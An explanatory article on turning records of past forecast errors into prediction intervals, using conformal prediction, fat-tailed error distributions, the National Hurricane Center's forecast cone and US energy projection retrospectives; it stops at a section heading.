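# How to turn a record of past forecast errors into prediction intervals

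## From a record of past errors to a prediction interval

A prediction interval is a range that a forecaster expects to contain a future outcome with a stated probability. For example, a weather service might forecast a high of 20 degrees for tomorrow, with a 90% chance that the true figure falls between 17 and 23. A statistician can derive the width of the range from a model of the process, using its equations to work out how much the outcome should vary. A forecaster who has predicted the same kind of thing many times can instead base the width on the size of past errors, which is a fair first guess at the size of the next one. Hurricane forecasters and some central banks set their published ranges this way.

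In 1971 the statisticians Williams and Goodman set out a general procedure for building prediction intervals from past errors. The forecaster goes through a series of observations, makes a forecast at each point using only the earlier data, collects the errors, and uses their distribution to set the limits for the next forecast. Gardner (1988) called it "so tedious that no applications since 1971 appear to have been reported". Cheap computing later made the procedure practical. Conformal prediction, which also sets the width of an interval from past errors, developed separately in machine learning. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published an early form in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer wrote the first book on it in 2005. Conformal methods come with a proof of how often the interval will contain the actual value.

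An error record is a list of past forecast errors, where each error is the outcome minus the forecast. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. Nominal coverage is the share the forecaster promises, and empirical coverage is the share observed. The miscoverage level, α, is the share of outcomes the forecaster allows to fall outside the intervals, so a 90% interval has α = 0.1.

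### One record, two intervals

Suppose a baker forecasts each evening how many loaves the shop will sell the next day. The errors over 19 days, in loaves, are

+5, −11, −2, +14, −8, +3, −17, +9, −6, +19, −13, +41, −4, +7, −22, −1, +12, −16, −10.

They happen to average zero. Tomorrow's forecast is 200 loaves.

The older method assumes that the errors come from a normal distribution, the bell curve. The baker then needs only the mean and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) to calculate any probability. The squares of the 19 errors add up to 4,086. Dividing by 18, one less than the number of errors, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 15.1. A normal variable lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time, so the 90% interval is 200 ± 24.8, or about 175 to 225 loaves. Strictly, the multiplier should be a little larger, because 19 errors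 give only an estimate of the true standard deviation. R. A. Fisher explained the correction in 1935, and here it widens the interval to ±26.8.

Conformal prediction ignores the shape of the distribution and works from ranks. In its simplest version, split conformal prediction, the baker strips the signs from the n past errors, sorts the sizes from smallest to largest, and takes the k-th smallest, where

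k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. That distance goes on either side of the forecast. Here (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, the 18th smallest size is 22, and the interval runs from 178 to 222. The word "split" refers to dividing the data in two, one part to build the forecasting model and the other to supply the errors. Errors on the data that shaped the model would usually be too small.

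| Nominal coverage | Normal approximation | Split conformal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | ±24.8 | ±22 |
| 95% | ±29.5 | ±41 |
| 99% | ±38.8 | no finite interval |

Most of the difference between the normal and conformal intervals comes from one day, when the shop sold 41 loaves more than forecast. That error raises the standard deviation, which would be 11.7 without it, and so widens the normal interval at every level. Its size doesn't affect the 90% conformal interval, where only its rank matters, but it sets the 95% conformal interval at ±41 loaves. At 99% the conformal rule requires the 20th smallest of 19 errors, which doesn't exist. The normal approximation still gives ±38.8, although one of the 19 past errors is already larger than that. Nineteen errors are too few to tell whether that was bad luck or the interval is too narrow.

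When the data are close to normal, the two approaches can agree almost exactly. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, compared them on 19 numbers that Emanuel Czuber's students generated in 1900. Each number is how many times a particular ball came up in 100 draws from an urn of six. Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of 9.55 to 23.51 for the twentieth number, and a conformal calculation based on distances from the average gives 10 to about 23.8. Because the outcome must be a whole number, both intervals amount to 10 to 23. The twentieth number was 16. Dropping the assumption of normality did not widen the interval here, but draws from an urn are a very favorable case.

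### Why ranks are enough

The proof assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling past and future errors would not change their joint distribution. Shafer and Vovk illustrate this with a bag of tiles, each with one error written on it. If the errors are exchangeable, then to someone who sees only the contents of the bag, each tile is equally likely to hold the last error. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable errors need not be independent.

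Tomorrow's error, still unknown, and the baker's 19 past errors make 20 in all. Ranked by size, tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any place from 1st (smallest) to 20th (largest). Tomorrow's sales miss the interval only if tomorrow's error is larger than the 18th smallest past error, which means that it ranks 19th or 20th among all 20. The chance of that is 2 in 20. In general, the coverage is exactly k/(n + 1) when no two errors tie, and ties can only raise it. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) also show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

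The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the forecasts, so bad forecasts make the interval wide but still valid.

The "+1" in the rule matters, at least for short records. With ten past errors, the ninth smallest covers 90% of them but has only a 9/11 chance, about 82%, of covering the next error. For 90% coverage, the rule therefore uses the tenth smallest.

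A forecaster can also easily lose the guarantee by accident. Suppose the baker tries two forecasting methods on the same 19 days, keeps the one with the smaller errors, and then builds the interval from those errors. That method probably did better partly by luck, so its past errors are likely to understate its future ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues include this problem as an exercise.

The guarantee is for coverage averaged over all occasions, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Conditional coverage, which is coverage in a given kind of situation, can be much worse. Say the bakery opens six days a week and Saturdays are hard to forecast. Intervals that cover 95% of outcomes on the other five days and only 65% on Saturdays still cover 90% overall.

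If the situations are few and known in advance, a forecaster can keep a separate record for each and apply the rule within it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that every group then gets its nominal coverage. Each record is shorter, however, since 19 working days contain only three or four Saturdays. For circumstances that vary continuously, such as temperature, no method can in general guarantee coverage at every value without further assumptions. A forecaster can still estimate how large errors tend to be in each situation and divide the past errors by that estimate before ranking them. The interval then widens on days when larger errors are expected. How well it fits those days depends on how good the estimate is.

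### How long the record must be

The blank in the baker's table follows from arithmetic. The k-th smallest error exists only if k is no larger than n, and this requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A 90% interval needs at least 9 past errors, a 95% interval 19, and a 99% interval 99. A bound that may fail once in ten million forecasts needs 9,999,999 past errors, which would take more than 27,000 years to collect at one forecast a day.

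With a shorter record the interval is, by convention, infinitely wide. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) note in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that such an interval satisfies the guarantee but has no practical use. They add that when the record is barely long enough, the estimated width can vary enormously from one record to another, because it depends on the largest one or two errors. A forecaster who wants at most a 5% chance of a miss on each side must apply the rule twice, once to the errors with their signs and once with the signs reversed, and needs 19 errors for a 90% interval instead of 9. The baker has exactly 19, and the resulting interval, 178 to 241, shows how lopsided the record is. Going beyond the largest recorded error requires an assumption about how the tail continues, and the river-flood case below is about whether such assumptions hold up.

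A record that meets the minimum length can still produce intervals that cover less than 90% of outcomes, because the promised 90% is the procedure's average coverage over all the records a forecaster might have started with. A baker whose record happens to contain few large errors gets intervals that are too narrow for as long as that record stays in use.

If the errors are drawn independently from one distribution, a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability, the interval's long-run coverage exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. The coverage equals the percentile of the k-th smallest error size in the true distribution of error sizes. Percentiles of random draws are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the coverage has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n numbers picked uniformly at random from that range, which is this Beta distribution.

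The mean of that distribution is k/(n + 1), the same as the marginal guarantee. Its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2) when (n + 1)α is a whole number. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so a nominal 90% interval may easily have true coverage of 87% or 93%. With the baker's 19 errors, the standard deviation is 6.5 points, and about one in twelve records of that size gives true coverage below 80%.

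*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) emphasises that the guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution. The lower tail determines how often a forecaster starts from a record that gives too little coverage. A forecaster can reduce that risk by using a larger error than the rule requires. If the baker uses the largest of the 19 errors instead of the 18th, the chance that true coverage falls short of 90% drops from 42% to 0.9^19, or about 14%. Getting that chance below 5% by using the largest error takes at least 29 errors.

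### Fat tails

An error distribution is fat-tailed when extreme errors occur far more often than in a normal distribution with the same spread. For example, most parcels arrive within a day of the estimate, but occasionally one arrives a month late.

Even careful measurements show this pattern. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) took 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities and divided the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined reported uncertainty. If the errors were normal and the reported uncertainties correct, this ratio would exceed five for about six pairs in ten million. It exceeded five for 2.0% of pairs in medical research, 2.4% in particle physics and 12% in comparisons between laboratories. Because the ratio uses the uncertainty that scientists reported rather than the actual spread of their results, these figures reflect both fat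 tails and overconfidence.

To see the effect of the tails alone, hold the spread fixed. Bailey found that Student t distributions, mostly with about 2 to 3 degrees of freedom, fitted the disagreements best. The Student t is a bell-shaped curve whose "degrees of freedom" set the thickness of its tails: the fewer, the fatter, while a very large number gives back the normal curve. With 3 degrees of freedom, and rescaled to have the same standard deviation as a normal distribution, it compares like this:

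| Distance from the mean | Normal, share outside | Student t (3 degrees of freedom), share outside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 1.4% |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.00006% | 0.32% |

The t column comes from a short formula. The share beyond x standard deviations is 1 − (2/π)(arctan x + x/(1 + x²)).

The first row is correct, though it may look like a misprint. With the total spread fixed, a few very large errors account for much of it, so the rest lie closer to the centre. The normal approximation is therefore adequate for a 95% interval on fat-tailed errors, and at 90% it is somewhat too wide, as it was for the baker. At three standard deviations it understates the frequency of misses by a factor of five, and at five standard deviations by a factor of more than 5,000. A bound that may fail once in ten million is 5.3 standard deviations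 under a normal distribution and about 162 under the t distribution.

A forecaster can check 95% intervals for years and find that they cover 95% of outcomes, yet learn almost nothing about whether the same bell curve is reliable further out in the tails.

The conformal guarantee holds even when the errors have fat tails, because the ranking argument applies to a distribution of any shape. But using that argument to build an interval that rarely misses requires a long record. A normal curve can give such an interval from a short record, but if the tails are fat, its probabilities for errors larger than any in the record are wrong by orders of magnitude.

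### When the errors change

Exchangeability fails when the error distribution changes over time, a condition called nonstationarity. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sudden breaks, gradual drift and seasonal patterns. Its example of a break is a website with a record of traffic forecast errors from January to November. On 1 December a viral video features the site, and its traffic permanently triples. Every forecast is now far too low, and the quantile of the old errors is no guide to the size of the new ones.

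A regime is a lasting state with its own error distribution. Financial markets are the standard example, since volatile days tend to cluster together, as do calm days. Suppose errors are normally distributed in both states but have three times the standard deviation in a crisis. A 90% interval built from errors recorded in calm periods would then cover about 42% of outcomes during a crisis.

Switching between regimes can also look like fat tails. If one day in ten belongs to the crisis and the forecaster pools all the errors, 1.8% of them lie beyond three standard deviations, against 0.27% for a normal distribution, even though neither state has fat tails on its own. A longer record helps if fat tails are the only problem. If there are regimes, it corrects the average coverage but leaves the intervals too wide in calm periods and too narrow in crises, so the forecaster also needs a way to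 tell which state the world is in.

Dependence between neighbouring errors also breaks exchangeability, but it usually does less harm. Stocker and colleagues show that split conformal intervals fall only slightly short of their nominal coverage when the error distribution is stable and dependence on the past fades quickly. They regard shifts in the distribution as the main problem. Diaz-Martinez, Wang and Moraga (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Tools in R*, warn that the classic methods can systematically fall short of nominal coverage on time series. Several newer methods reweight or update the record as conditions change, and a later case compares seven of them on economic data.

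Dependence does reduce the information in a record. The effective number of errors is how many independent errors a correlated or weighted record is worth, and it depends on what the forecaster uses the record for. For estimating the average error, if each error has a correlation ρ with the one before and the correlation fades geometrically, n errors are worth roughly n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. A hundred errors with ρ = 0.5 are worth about 33. Weighting also reduces the effective number. If the weight of each error shrinks by 2% for every step into the past, the usual formula (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) gives about 99 equally weighted errors, even if the record is infinitely long.

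For coverage, the Beta law provides a more direct measure. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), a study of fast substitutes for slow computer simulations, uses an "equivalent calibration set size". This is the number of past errors split conformal intervals would need to have the same distribution of coverage as the method being tested. If the true coverage of a method's 90% intervals has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, its equivalent size is 99 independent errors, however long its actual record is.

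When forecast periods overlap, a record of errors can hold much less information than the same number of independent errors would. Monthly forecasts of inflation a year ahead produce 120 errors in ten years, but neighbouring forecasts share eleven months, so many of the same surprises affect both errors. Only ten of the forecast periods don't overlap. If all 120 errors were independent, they would support a 99% interval, but ten independent errors barely support a 90% one.

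## The hurricane forecast cone

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the paths of tropical cyclones (tropical storms and hurricanes) in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. With each forecast it publishes a map showing a cone that widens from the storm's current position. The cone is a two-dimensional prediction interval that shows where the centre of the storm will probably go. Its width is based on a count of past forecast errors, without assuming that they follow a bell curve. Wind, rain and flooding can reach far outside the cone.

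### How the Center draws it

Every six hours the Center forecasts where the storm's centre will be at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season its staff reconstruct the path each storm took and measure the track error, which is the distance between each forecast position and the actual one. For each lead time, they pool the errors of the past five years and find the distance that two-thirds of them did not exceed. They use this distance as the radius of a circle around the forecast position, and the cone is the area the circles sweep out along the forecast track.

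The National Hurricane Center (2026) lists the Atlantic radii for 2026 and their changes from 2025. The numbers of errors in the table come from the *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

| Hours ahead | 2026 radius (nautical miles) | 2025 radius (nautical miles) | Errors behind the 2025 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
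| 12 | 25 | 26 | 1,824 |
| 24 | 39 | 39 | 1,619 |
| 36 | 49 | 52 | 1,432 |
| 48 | 62 | 67 | 1,270 |
| 60 | 77 | 82 | 1,114 |
| 72 | 95 | 100 | 969 |
| 96 | 134 | 142 | 722 |
| 120 | 200 | 213 | 531 |

The radius of the 2026 circles grows from 46 km (25 nautical miles) at 12 hours to 370 km (200 nautical miles) at five days. When the cone first appeared in 2002, the radius was the average error of the previous ten years. An average doesn't correspond to any particular probability, and in 2007 the National Hurricane Center switched to the 67th percentile of five years of errors.

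This is nearly the split conformal rule with α = 1/3. For the 531 five-day errors behind the 2025 cone, that rule selects the 355th smallest. Two-thirds of 531 is 354, so the "+1" raises the rank by only one. The rule works for forecasts that are points on a map because the ranking argument requires only one number per forecast, here the distance between the forecast and actual positions.

The two-thirds figure applies to each circle separately, but people look at the whole cone. Storms are inside all eight circles at the corresponding times at most two-thirds of the time, and probably less often. A storm can also be outside a circle at its forecast time and still be in the cone. For example, a storm that follows the forecast line at 10 knots but runs 12 hours late is 120 nautical miles behind its forecast position. That puts it well outside the 72-hour circle, although it never leaves the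 cone.

The record also excludes some forecasts, because the Center counts an error only if the system was still a tropical cyclone at the target time. Storms that die out or turn into ordinary higher-latitude storms within five days contribute no five-day errors. In 2025 the Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts and obtained 64 five-day errors. The nominal coverage therefore applies only to storms that are still tropical cyclones at the target time.

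### Five years as a compromise

The larger departure from the conformal rule is that the forecast errors are not exchangeable. Their size varies from season to season and has fallen considerably over the decades.

One season of errors is not enough because, as the National Hurricane Center (2026) explains on its verification page, errors depend on where storms travel. They are usually small in years when most storms cross the low latitudes in the steady trade winds. They can be larger when many storms move into the westerly winds farther north, as can happen in El Niño years, when the tropical Pacific is unusually warm. Pooling five seasons evens this out. But it also assumes that the next season's errors will resemble those of the last five, and errors have been falling. According to Cangialosi and colleagues, four- and five-day errors in the Atlantic fell by about 60–70% over 20 years,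 or roughly 5% a year. The middle of the 2021–25 record is three years before the 2026 season, so at that pace the recorded errors would be about 17% too large for 2026.

The effect on coverage can be worked out if the errors are circular normal, meaning that the north–south and east–west misses are independent and follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The share of errors larger than a distance r is then exp(−r²/2σ²). The two-thirds circle is the one for which this share is 1/3. If all errors later change in size by a factor s while the circle stays the same, the share inside it becomes

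1 − 3^(−1/s²).

With three years of improvement at 5% a year, s is 0.86 and the circle holds 78% of outcomes instead of 67%.

Actual progress is less regular. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami who charts the cone's size every year, wrote in 2025 that improvement was slowing and had perhaps reached its limit at some lead times. But the 2026 cone was about 4–8% smaller than the previous year's, except at 24 hours, where it did not change.

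The 2025 season gives a rough test of the cone on errors that were not used to set it. Average Atlantic errors were 5–14% below their 2020–24 level, depending on the lead time. If only the scale of the errors changed, the formula implies that the 2025 circles held about 70–77% of the storm positions. In the eastern Pacific, where errors were 17–32% lower, the same calculation gives about 80–90%. These estimates would be a few percentage points lower if the errors had fatter tails than a normal curve. The National Hurricane Center (2026) publishes the individual errors back to 1970, so an exact count is possible.

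Better forecasting does not explain all of that surplus. CLIPER5, a simple statistical model that ignores the current state of the atmosphere, also had errors 5–15% smaller than usual at most lead times in the eastern Pacific that year, which suggests that the storms were easier to predict. A season of harder-to-predict storms could lower coverage, and 2026 brought a very strong El Niño.

### AI models in the official forecast

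Traditional weather models solve the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. AI weather models learn from decades of past data how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and they run much faster. The Center used them in its live forecasting for the first time in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues compared Google DeepMind's hurricane model with the official forecast on the same set of cases:

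| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The figures are average track errors in nautical miles. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett said that the official forecast is more skillful and consistent than any individual model. The 2025 accuracy figures mostly don't support this, although the five-day comparison includes only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts.

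DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, showing that up to 6 September the model's five-day track errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones. By October the official forecast openly relied on the model. The Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) said that the forecast track leaned on DeepMind's model and on a weighted blend of several models, which had been "our best performing track guidance this year". Isaias came ashore at Destin, Florida, close to where DeepMind's model had placed it. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reported that the traditional American and European models had track errors more than double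 the five-year average.

The record behind the 2026 cone therefore contains four seasons of forecasts made without these models and one in which forecasters were still learning to use them. New errors accumulate slowly. Forecasters issued only 240 forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025, against a long-term average of about 325, and NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reported ten named storms in 2026, one of which became a hurricane. The 2030 cone will be the first based entirely on seasons with AI guidance. If, before then, official five-day errors fell to 30% below those in the record, the circle meant to hold two-thirds of outcomes would hold about 89%.

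Forecasts have also improved for reasons other than AI. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) found that official Atlantic forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024, before the new AI models came into use.

One remedy would be to retrain today's AI model without the storms of 2021–25, then run it on those storms and collect its errors. DeepMind trained the model on about 45 years of cyclone records, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), so without retraining the errors would come out too small. Even with retraining, this would not reproduce the official forecast, which includes human judgement that nobody can rerun.

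### Many forecasts, few storms

The 240 Atlantic forecasts of 2025 came mostly from 13 named storms, or about 18 forecasts per storm. A five-day forecast and the next one, issued six hours later, share 114 of their 120 hours, so if the forecaster misjudges the winds steering a storm, both will usually be wrong in the same direction. Local 10 reports that the Center's forecasters also change the track gradually, giving up some accuracy so that people planning an evacuation don't face a forecast that swings back and forth. As a result, an error in one forecast partly carries over into the next.

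The 2025 figures show how strong the dependence can be. The average five-day error in the Atlantic was 162 nautical miles. If the 64 errors had pointed in independent, random directions, they would mostly have cancelled, leaving an average displacement of about 162/√64, or 20 nautical miles. The actual displacement was 120, with the forecasts too far to the east-northeast. A few long-lived storms may have dominated the sample, or the forecasts may have had a common bias that season. Either way, the 64 errors gave far less information than 64 independent ones would have. Over 2020–24, the displacement was only 11 nautical miles, close to the 8 that independent errors would give, which is a good reason to pool several seasons.

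A smaller effective number of errors makes the cone's true coverage less certain. If the 531 errors were independent, the five-day circle's coverage would have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points under the Beta law from the previous section. If they were equivalent to only 50 independent errors, the standard deviation would be 6.5 points.

Clustering also means that the misses fall mainly on certain storms. The cone has the same dimensions for every storm in a season, so, as McNoldy points out, it doesn't show how predictable a particular storm is. In 2025, the five-day errors for Hurricane Melissa were about half the 2020–24 average, according to NOAA, the Center's parent agency. Those for Imelda and Fernand were much larger than for the season's strong storms. The two-thirds rate can therefore be far off for the one storm threatening a coast. Under the circular normal formula, a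 storm with errors half the usual size stays inside the circles 99% of the time, and a storm with errors twice the usual size stays inside them 24% of the time.

Some of the difference is predictable. Cangialosi and colleagues found that track errors tend to be smaller for stronger storms, and smaller still when US coastal watches or warnings are in effect, probably because aircraft collect more data then. So the cone is likely to be too wide for a major hurricane near the US coast and too narrow for a weak storm far out at sea. The Center could draw separate cones for such groups.

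### The experimental cone of 2026

In 2026 the Center began testing a second cone, which uses ellipses instead of circles and the 90th percentile instead of the 67th. The ellipses separate along-track error, which is how far the storm is ahead of or behind its forecast position, from cross-track error, which is how far it is to the left or right. A circle allows equally for both, even when one tends to be larger. For a storm heading straight for a coast, along-track error makes the forecast wrong about when it arrives, and cross-track error about where. For Isaias, the traditional models put landfall too far west and at least a day late.

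If errors are circular normal, a 90% circle has a radius about 1.45 times that of a two-thirds circle. The two-thirds radius satisfies r² = 2σ² ln 3 and the 90% radius satisfies r² = 2σ² ln 10, so their ratio is √(ln 10 / ln 3). The radius of the 72-hour circle of 2025 would grow from 100 to 145 nautical miles.

The actual errors appear to have fatter tails than a circular normal distribution. Cangialosi and colleagues note that the average error exceeds the median at every lead time because a few very large misses, such as those for Philippe in 2023, pull it up. This is weak evidence by itself, since the average is also about 6% above the median for circular normal errors. The ratio of the two-thirds radius to the average error is a better check. It is 1.18 for circular normal errors but was only 1.10 to 1.15 for the 2020–24 errors. At 72 hours it was 1.11, which matches a circular version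 of the Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. In that distribution the 90% radius is 1.66 times the two-thirds radius, so the 100-mile circle would have to grow to about 166 miles to contain 90% of errors. The Center avoids choosing between the two distributions by taking the 90th percentile directly from the record, which is long enough for this.

The Center expects 90% of storm centres to fall inside each ellipse, and describes the axes as "based on" the 90th percentiles of the two kinds of error. If each half-axis equals its own percentile, fewer than 90% will fall inside. If the errors are independent and normal, both stay within their limits 81% of the time, but the ellipse excludes the corners of the rectangle formed by those limits, so it contains only 74% of storm centres. Both axes would have to be 30% longer to reach 90%. The conformal approach can find the right enlargement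 without assuming normality. It calculates the factor by which each past forecast's ellipse would have to be scaled to just reach the storm's actual position, then scales the new ellipse by the 90th percentile of those factors.

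## United States energy projections

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the Department of Energy, gets only one new forecast error a year at each horizon, whereas hurricane forecasters collect hundreds within a few years. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook* projects US energy production, use and prices for decades ahead. The central projection, long known as the Reference case, assumes that current laws stay in force. Side cases vary one or a few assumptions, such as economic growth or the oil price. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) has eleven cases running to 2050, none with a probability attached.

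EIA also publishes comparisons of old projections with outcomes. In its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), the average miss over 1994–2021 was 7.4% for electricity sales, 9.2% for total energy use and about 45% for the price of imported oil. These averages pool short-range projections with much longer ones, so an interval for a particular year requires errors grouped by horizon.

### Testing four distributions

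Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, sorted them this way for 18 quantities, using the Outlooks of 1982–2016 and outcomes for 1985–2015. This gave 31 errors at the shortest horizons and 19 at twelve years. They treated the Reference case as the forecast and defined the error as forecast divided by outcome, minus one, so a projection that was too high has a positive error, the reverse of the sign used so far.

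Percentage error is lopsided for prices. If the projection is $4 and the price turns out to be $2, the error is +100%, but with the two numbers swapped it is −50%. A projection can be too high by any percentage but cannot be more than 100% too low. For prices, Kaack and colleagues used the natural logarithm of forecast divided by outcome, which gives +0.69 and −0.69 in these two cases. The limits of an interval then come from multiplying and dividing the projection by a factor, instead of adding and subtracting an amount, so the lower limit cannot fall below zero. Five years ahead, log errors in the natural gas price had a standard deviation of 0.608. For a 90% interval, the factor is e^(1.645 × 0.608), or about 2.7, so a projection of $4 has a range of $1.47 to $10.87.

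They then compared four distributions. Two consist of the past errors themselves, either unchanged or shifted so that their median is zero. Without the shift, past projections that ran too high move the whole new distribution down. The other two are normal distributions centred on the Reference case. One has the standard deviation of the past errors, and the other has the standard deviation of past changes in the quantity itself over the same number of years, which is useful when a forecaster has only a short record.

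Kaack and colleagues set the distributions using data from 1985–2002 and tested them on the Outlooks of 2003–2014, except 2009. They ranked the distributions by continuous ranked probability score, averaged over horizons of two to nine years. Distributions that put their probability close to the outcome score better.

| Distribution | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|
| Normal, from past errors | 9: oil production, natural gas price (nominal and real), gas consumption, gas production, coal consumption, electricity sales, commercial energy use, transport energy use |
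| Normal, from past changes in the quantity | 3: oil price (nominal and real), petroleum consumption |
| Past errors, median shifted to zero | 4: coal price (nominal and real), electricity price, total energy use |
| Past errors as they stand | 2: coal production, residential energy use |

For 11 of the 18 quantities, the best method scored less than 3% better than the second best. Without the outcomes for 2015, the normal distribution based on past changes would have scored best for natural gas prices and consumption. There were also few outcomes to score, 11 for forecasts two years ahead and 5 for forecasts nine years ahead.

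### Why the normal distribution did well

The fairest way to test the normal shape is to compare it with the shifted errors, because both distributions have their median at the Reference case. The normal distribution based on past errors scored better than the shifted errors for at least 12 quantities and worse for 4.

One reason is that extreme quantiles of a short record are noisy because they depend on only a few errors, whereas the standard deviation uses all of them. By 2002 there were only about 18 errors for forecasts two years ahead and 11 for forecasts nine years ahead. If the errors are normally distributed, estimating the 95th percentile equally precisely takes about 3.3 times as many errors by ranking as by calculating a standard deviation. Part of that advantage comes from assuming that the errors are symmetric. Split conformal prediction, which ranks errors by absolute size,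 needs only about 1.6 times as many as the standard deviation method.

The empirical distribution also gives no probability to errors outside the recorded range, whereas a normal distribution gives them some. With 11 recorded errors, the next one has a 2 in 12 chance of falling outside that range.

The ranked errors did better where the errors clearly didn't follow a normal distribution. Coal prices were below the projections for a long period and then above them, so their errors form two humps, which taking logarithms doesn't remove. Electricity price errors behave similarly. These are three of the four quantities for which the shifted errors performed best.

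Leaving the errors unshifted usually gave worse results, because the direction of past errors was a poor guide to the direction of new ones. Correcting the Reference case by the median past error made it less accurate for every quantity except coal production and residential energy use, the two for which unshifted errors gave better results. Kaack and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the errors that seemed most relevant to current conditions, but this helped only in some cases.

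The range between the highest and lowest scenarios contained only 13.7% of outcomes on average, and did much worse than the normal distribution. EIA designs the side cases to show the effect of changing one or a few assumptions, but growth, technology, prices and laws can all depart from the Reference case at once. Kaack and colleagues also tried a more generous interpretation of the scenarios, using a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the distance to the farther scenario. The best distribution based on historical data still performed better, at 95% confidence, for every quantity except petroleum consumption. That confidence is probably too high, because the test treats neighbouring errors as independent.

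The test decade was also unusual in that many trends flattened or reversed. Repeating the last known value would have been more accurate than the Reference case for 10 of the 18 quantities. A ranking from that decade may not hold in one with faster change.

### Fat tails from an uncertain standard deviation

In an older analysis of the same Outlooks, *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994) found much less support for the normal distribution. Across projections for more than 170 energy-producing and energy-consuming sectors, it failed to account for the frequency of extreme outcomes.

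In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) took projections for 1990 made in 1983, 1985 and 1987, treated half the distance between the low and high projections as one standard deviation, and expressed each error as a multiple of it. The 1987 projections were somewhat more accurate than those of 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so large errors relative to the range were about as common. Projections for broad sectors were no more reliable by this measure than those for individual ones.

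He explained the pattern by supposing that errors are normal but that forecasters misjudge their standard deviation. Let t be the true standard deviation divided by the stated one. If t varies from case to case, the misses follow a mixture of normal curves of different widths:

p(x) = ∫ f(t) · (1/(t√(2π))) · exp(−x²/(2t²)) dt,

where x is the miss in stated standard deviations and f(t) is the distribution of t. Shlyakhter assumed that t is never below 1, since experts are mostly overconfident, and that above 1 it falls off like half a bell curve with spread u. At u = 0 the stated uncertainty is always right and the errors are normal.

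For large u or x, the tail is close to exponential. An error of size x requires both a large t, whose probability falls roughly as exp(−t²/(2u²)), and a draw of size x from the wider curve, which adds a factor of exp(−x²/(2t²)). The product is greatest at t = √(u|x|), where it equals exp(−|x|/u). With u = 1, an error of ten stated standard deviations typically comes from a case in which the true standard deviation was about three times the stated one. That combination is far more likely than a ten-standard-deviation draw from a single normal curve.

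Shlyakhter found that u was about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for energy and population projections. He used u = 3.4 in his graph of the energy errors. The table lists the shares calculated from his formula next to the disagreements Bailey counted between particle physics measurements.

| Miss, in stated standard deviations | Normal | u = 1 | u = 3.4 | Particle physics (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
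| More than 1 | 32% | 55% | 72% | 41% |
| More than 3 | 0.27% | 11% | 35% | 7.5% |
| More than 5 | 0.00006% | 1.8% | 18% | 2.4% |
| More than 10 | practically never | 0.02% | 3.7% | 0.4% |

At five standard deviations, the curve for u = 1 is close to Bailey's count, but at ten it is too low by a factor of almost 20. Shlyakhter could not have seen this in his own physical data, because he excluded deviations above ten to keep out blunders. Bailey's Student t curves also describe a normal distribution with an uncertain standard deviation, but they assume that very large underestimates of the standard deviation are more common. Their tails follow a power law, which falls more slowly than an exponential. In Bailey's comparisons between laboratories, where no laboratory knew the others' results, an interval had to extend 9.0 stated standard deviations each way to contain 95% of disagreements,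 instead of the usual 1.96.

A short record of errors leaves their standard deviation uncertain, even when nobody is overconfident. With eleven errors, Fisher's correction for this uncertainty raises the multiplier for a 90% interval from 1.645 to 1.81.

### Whether the findings conflict

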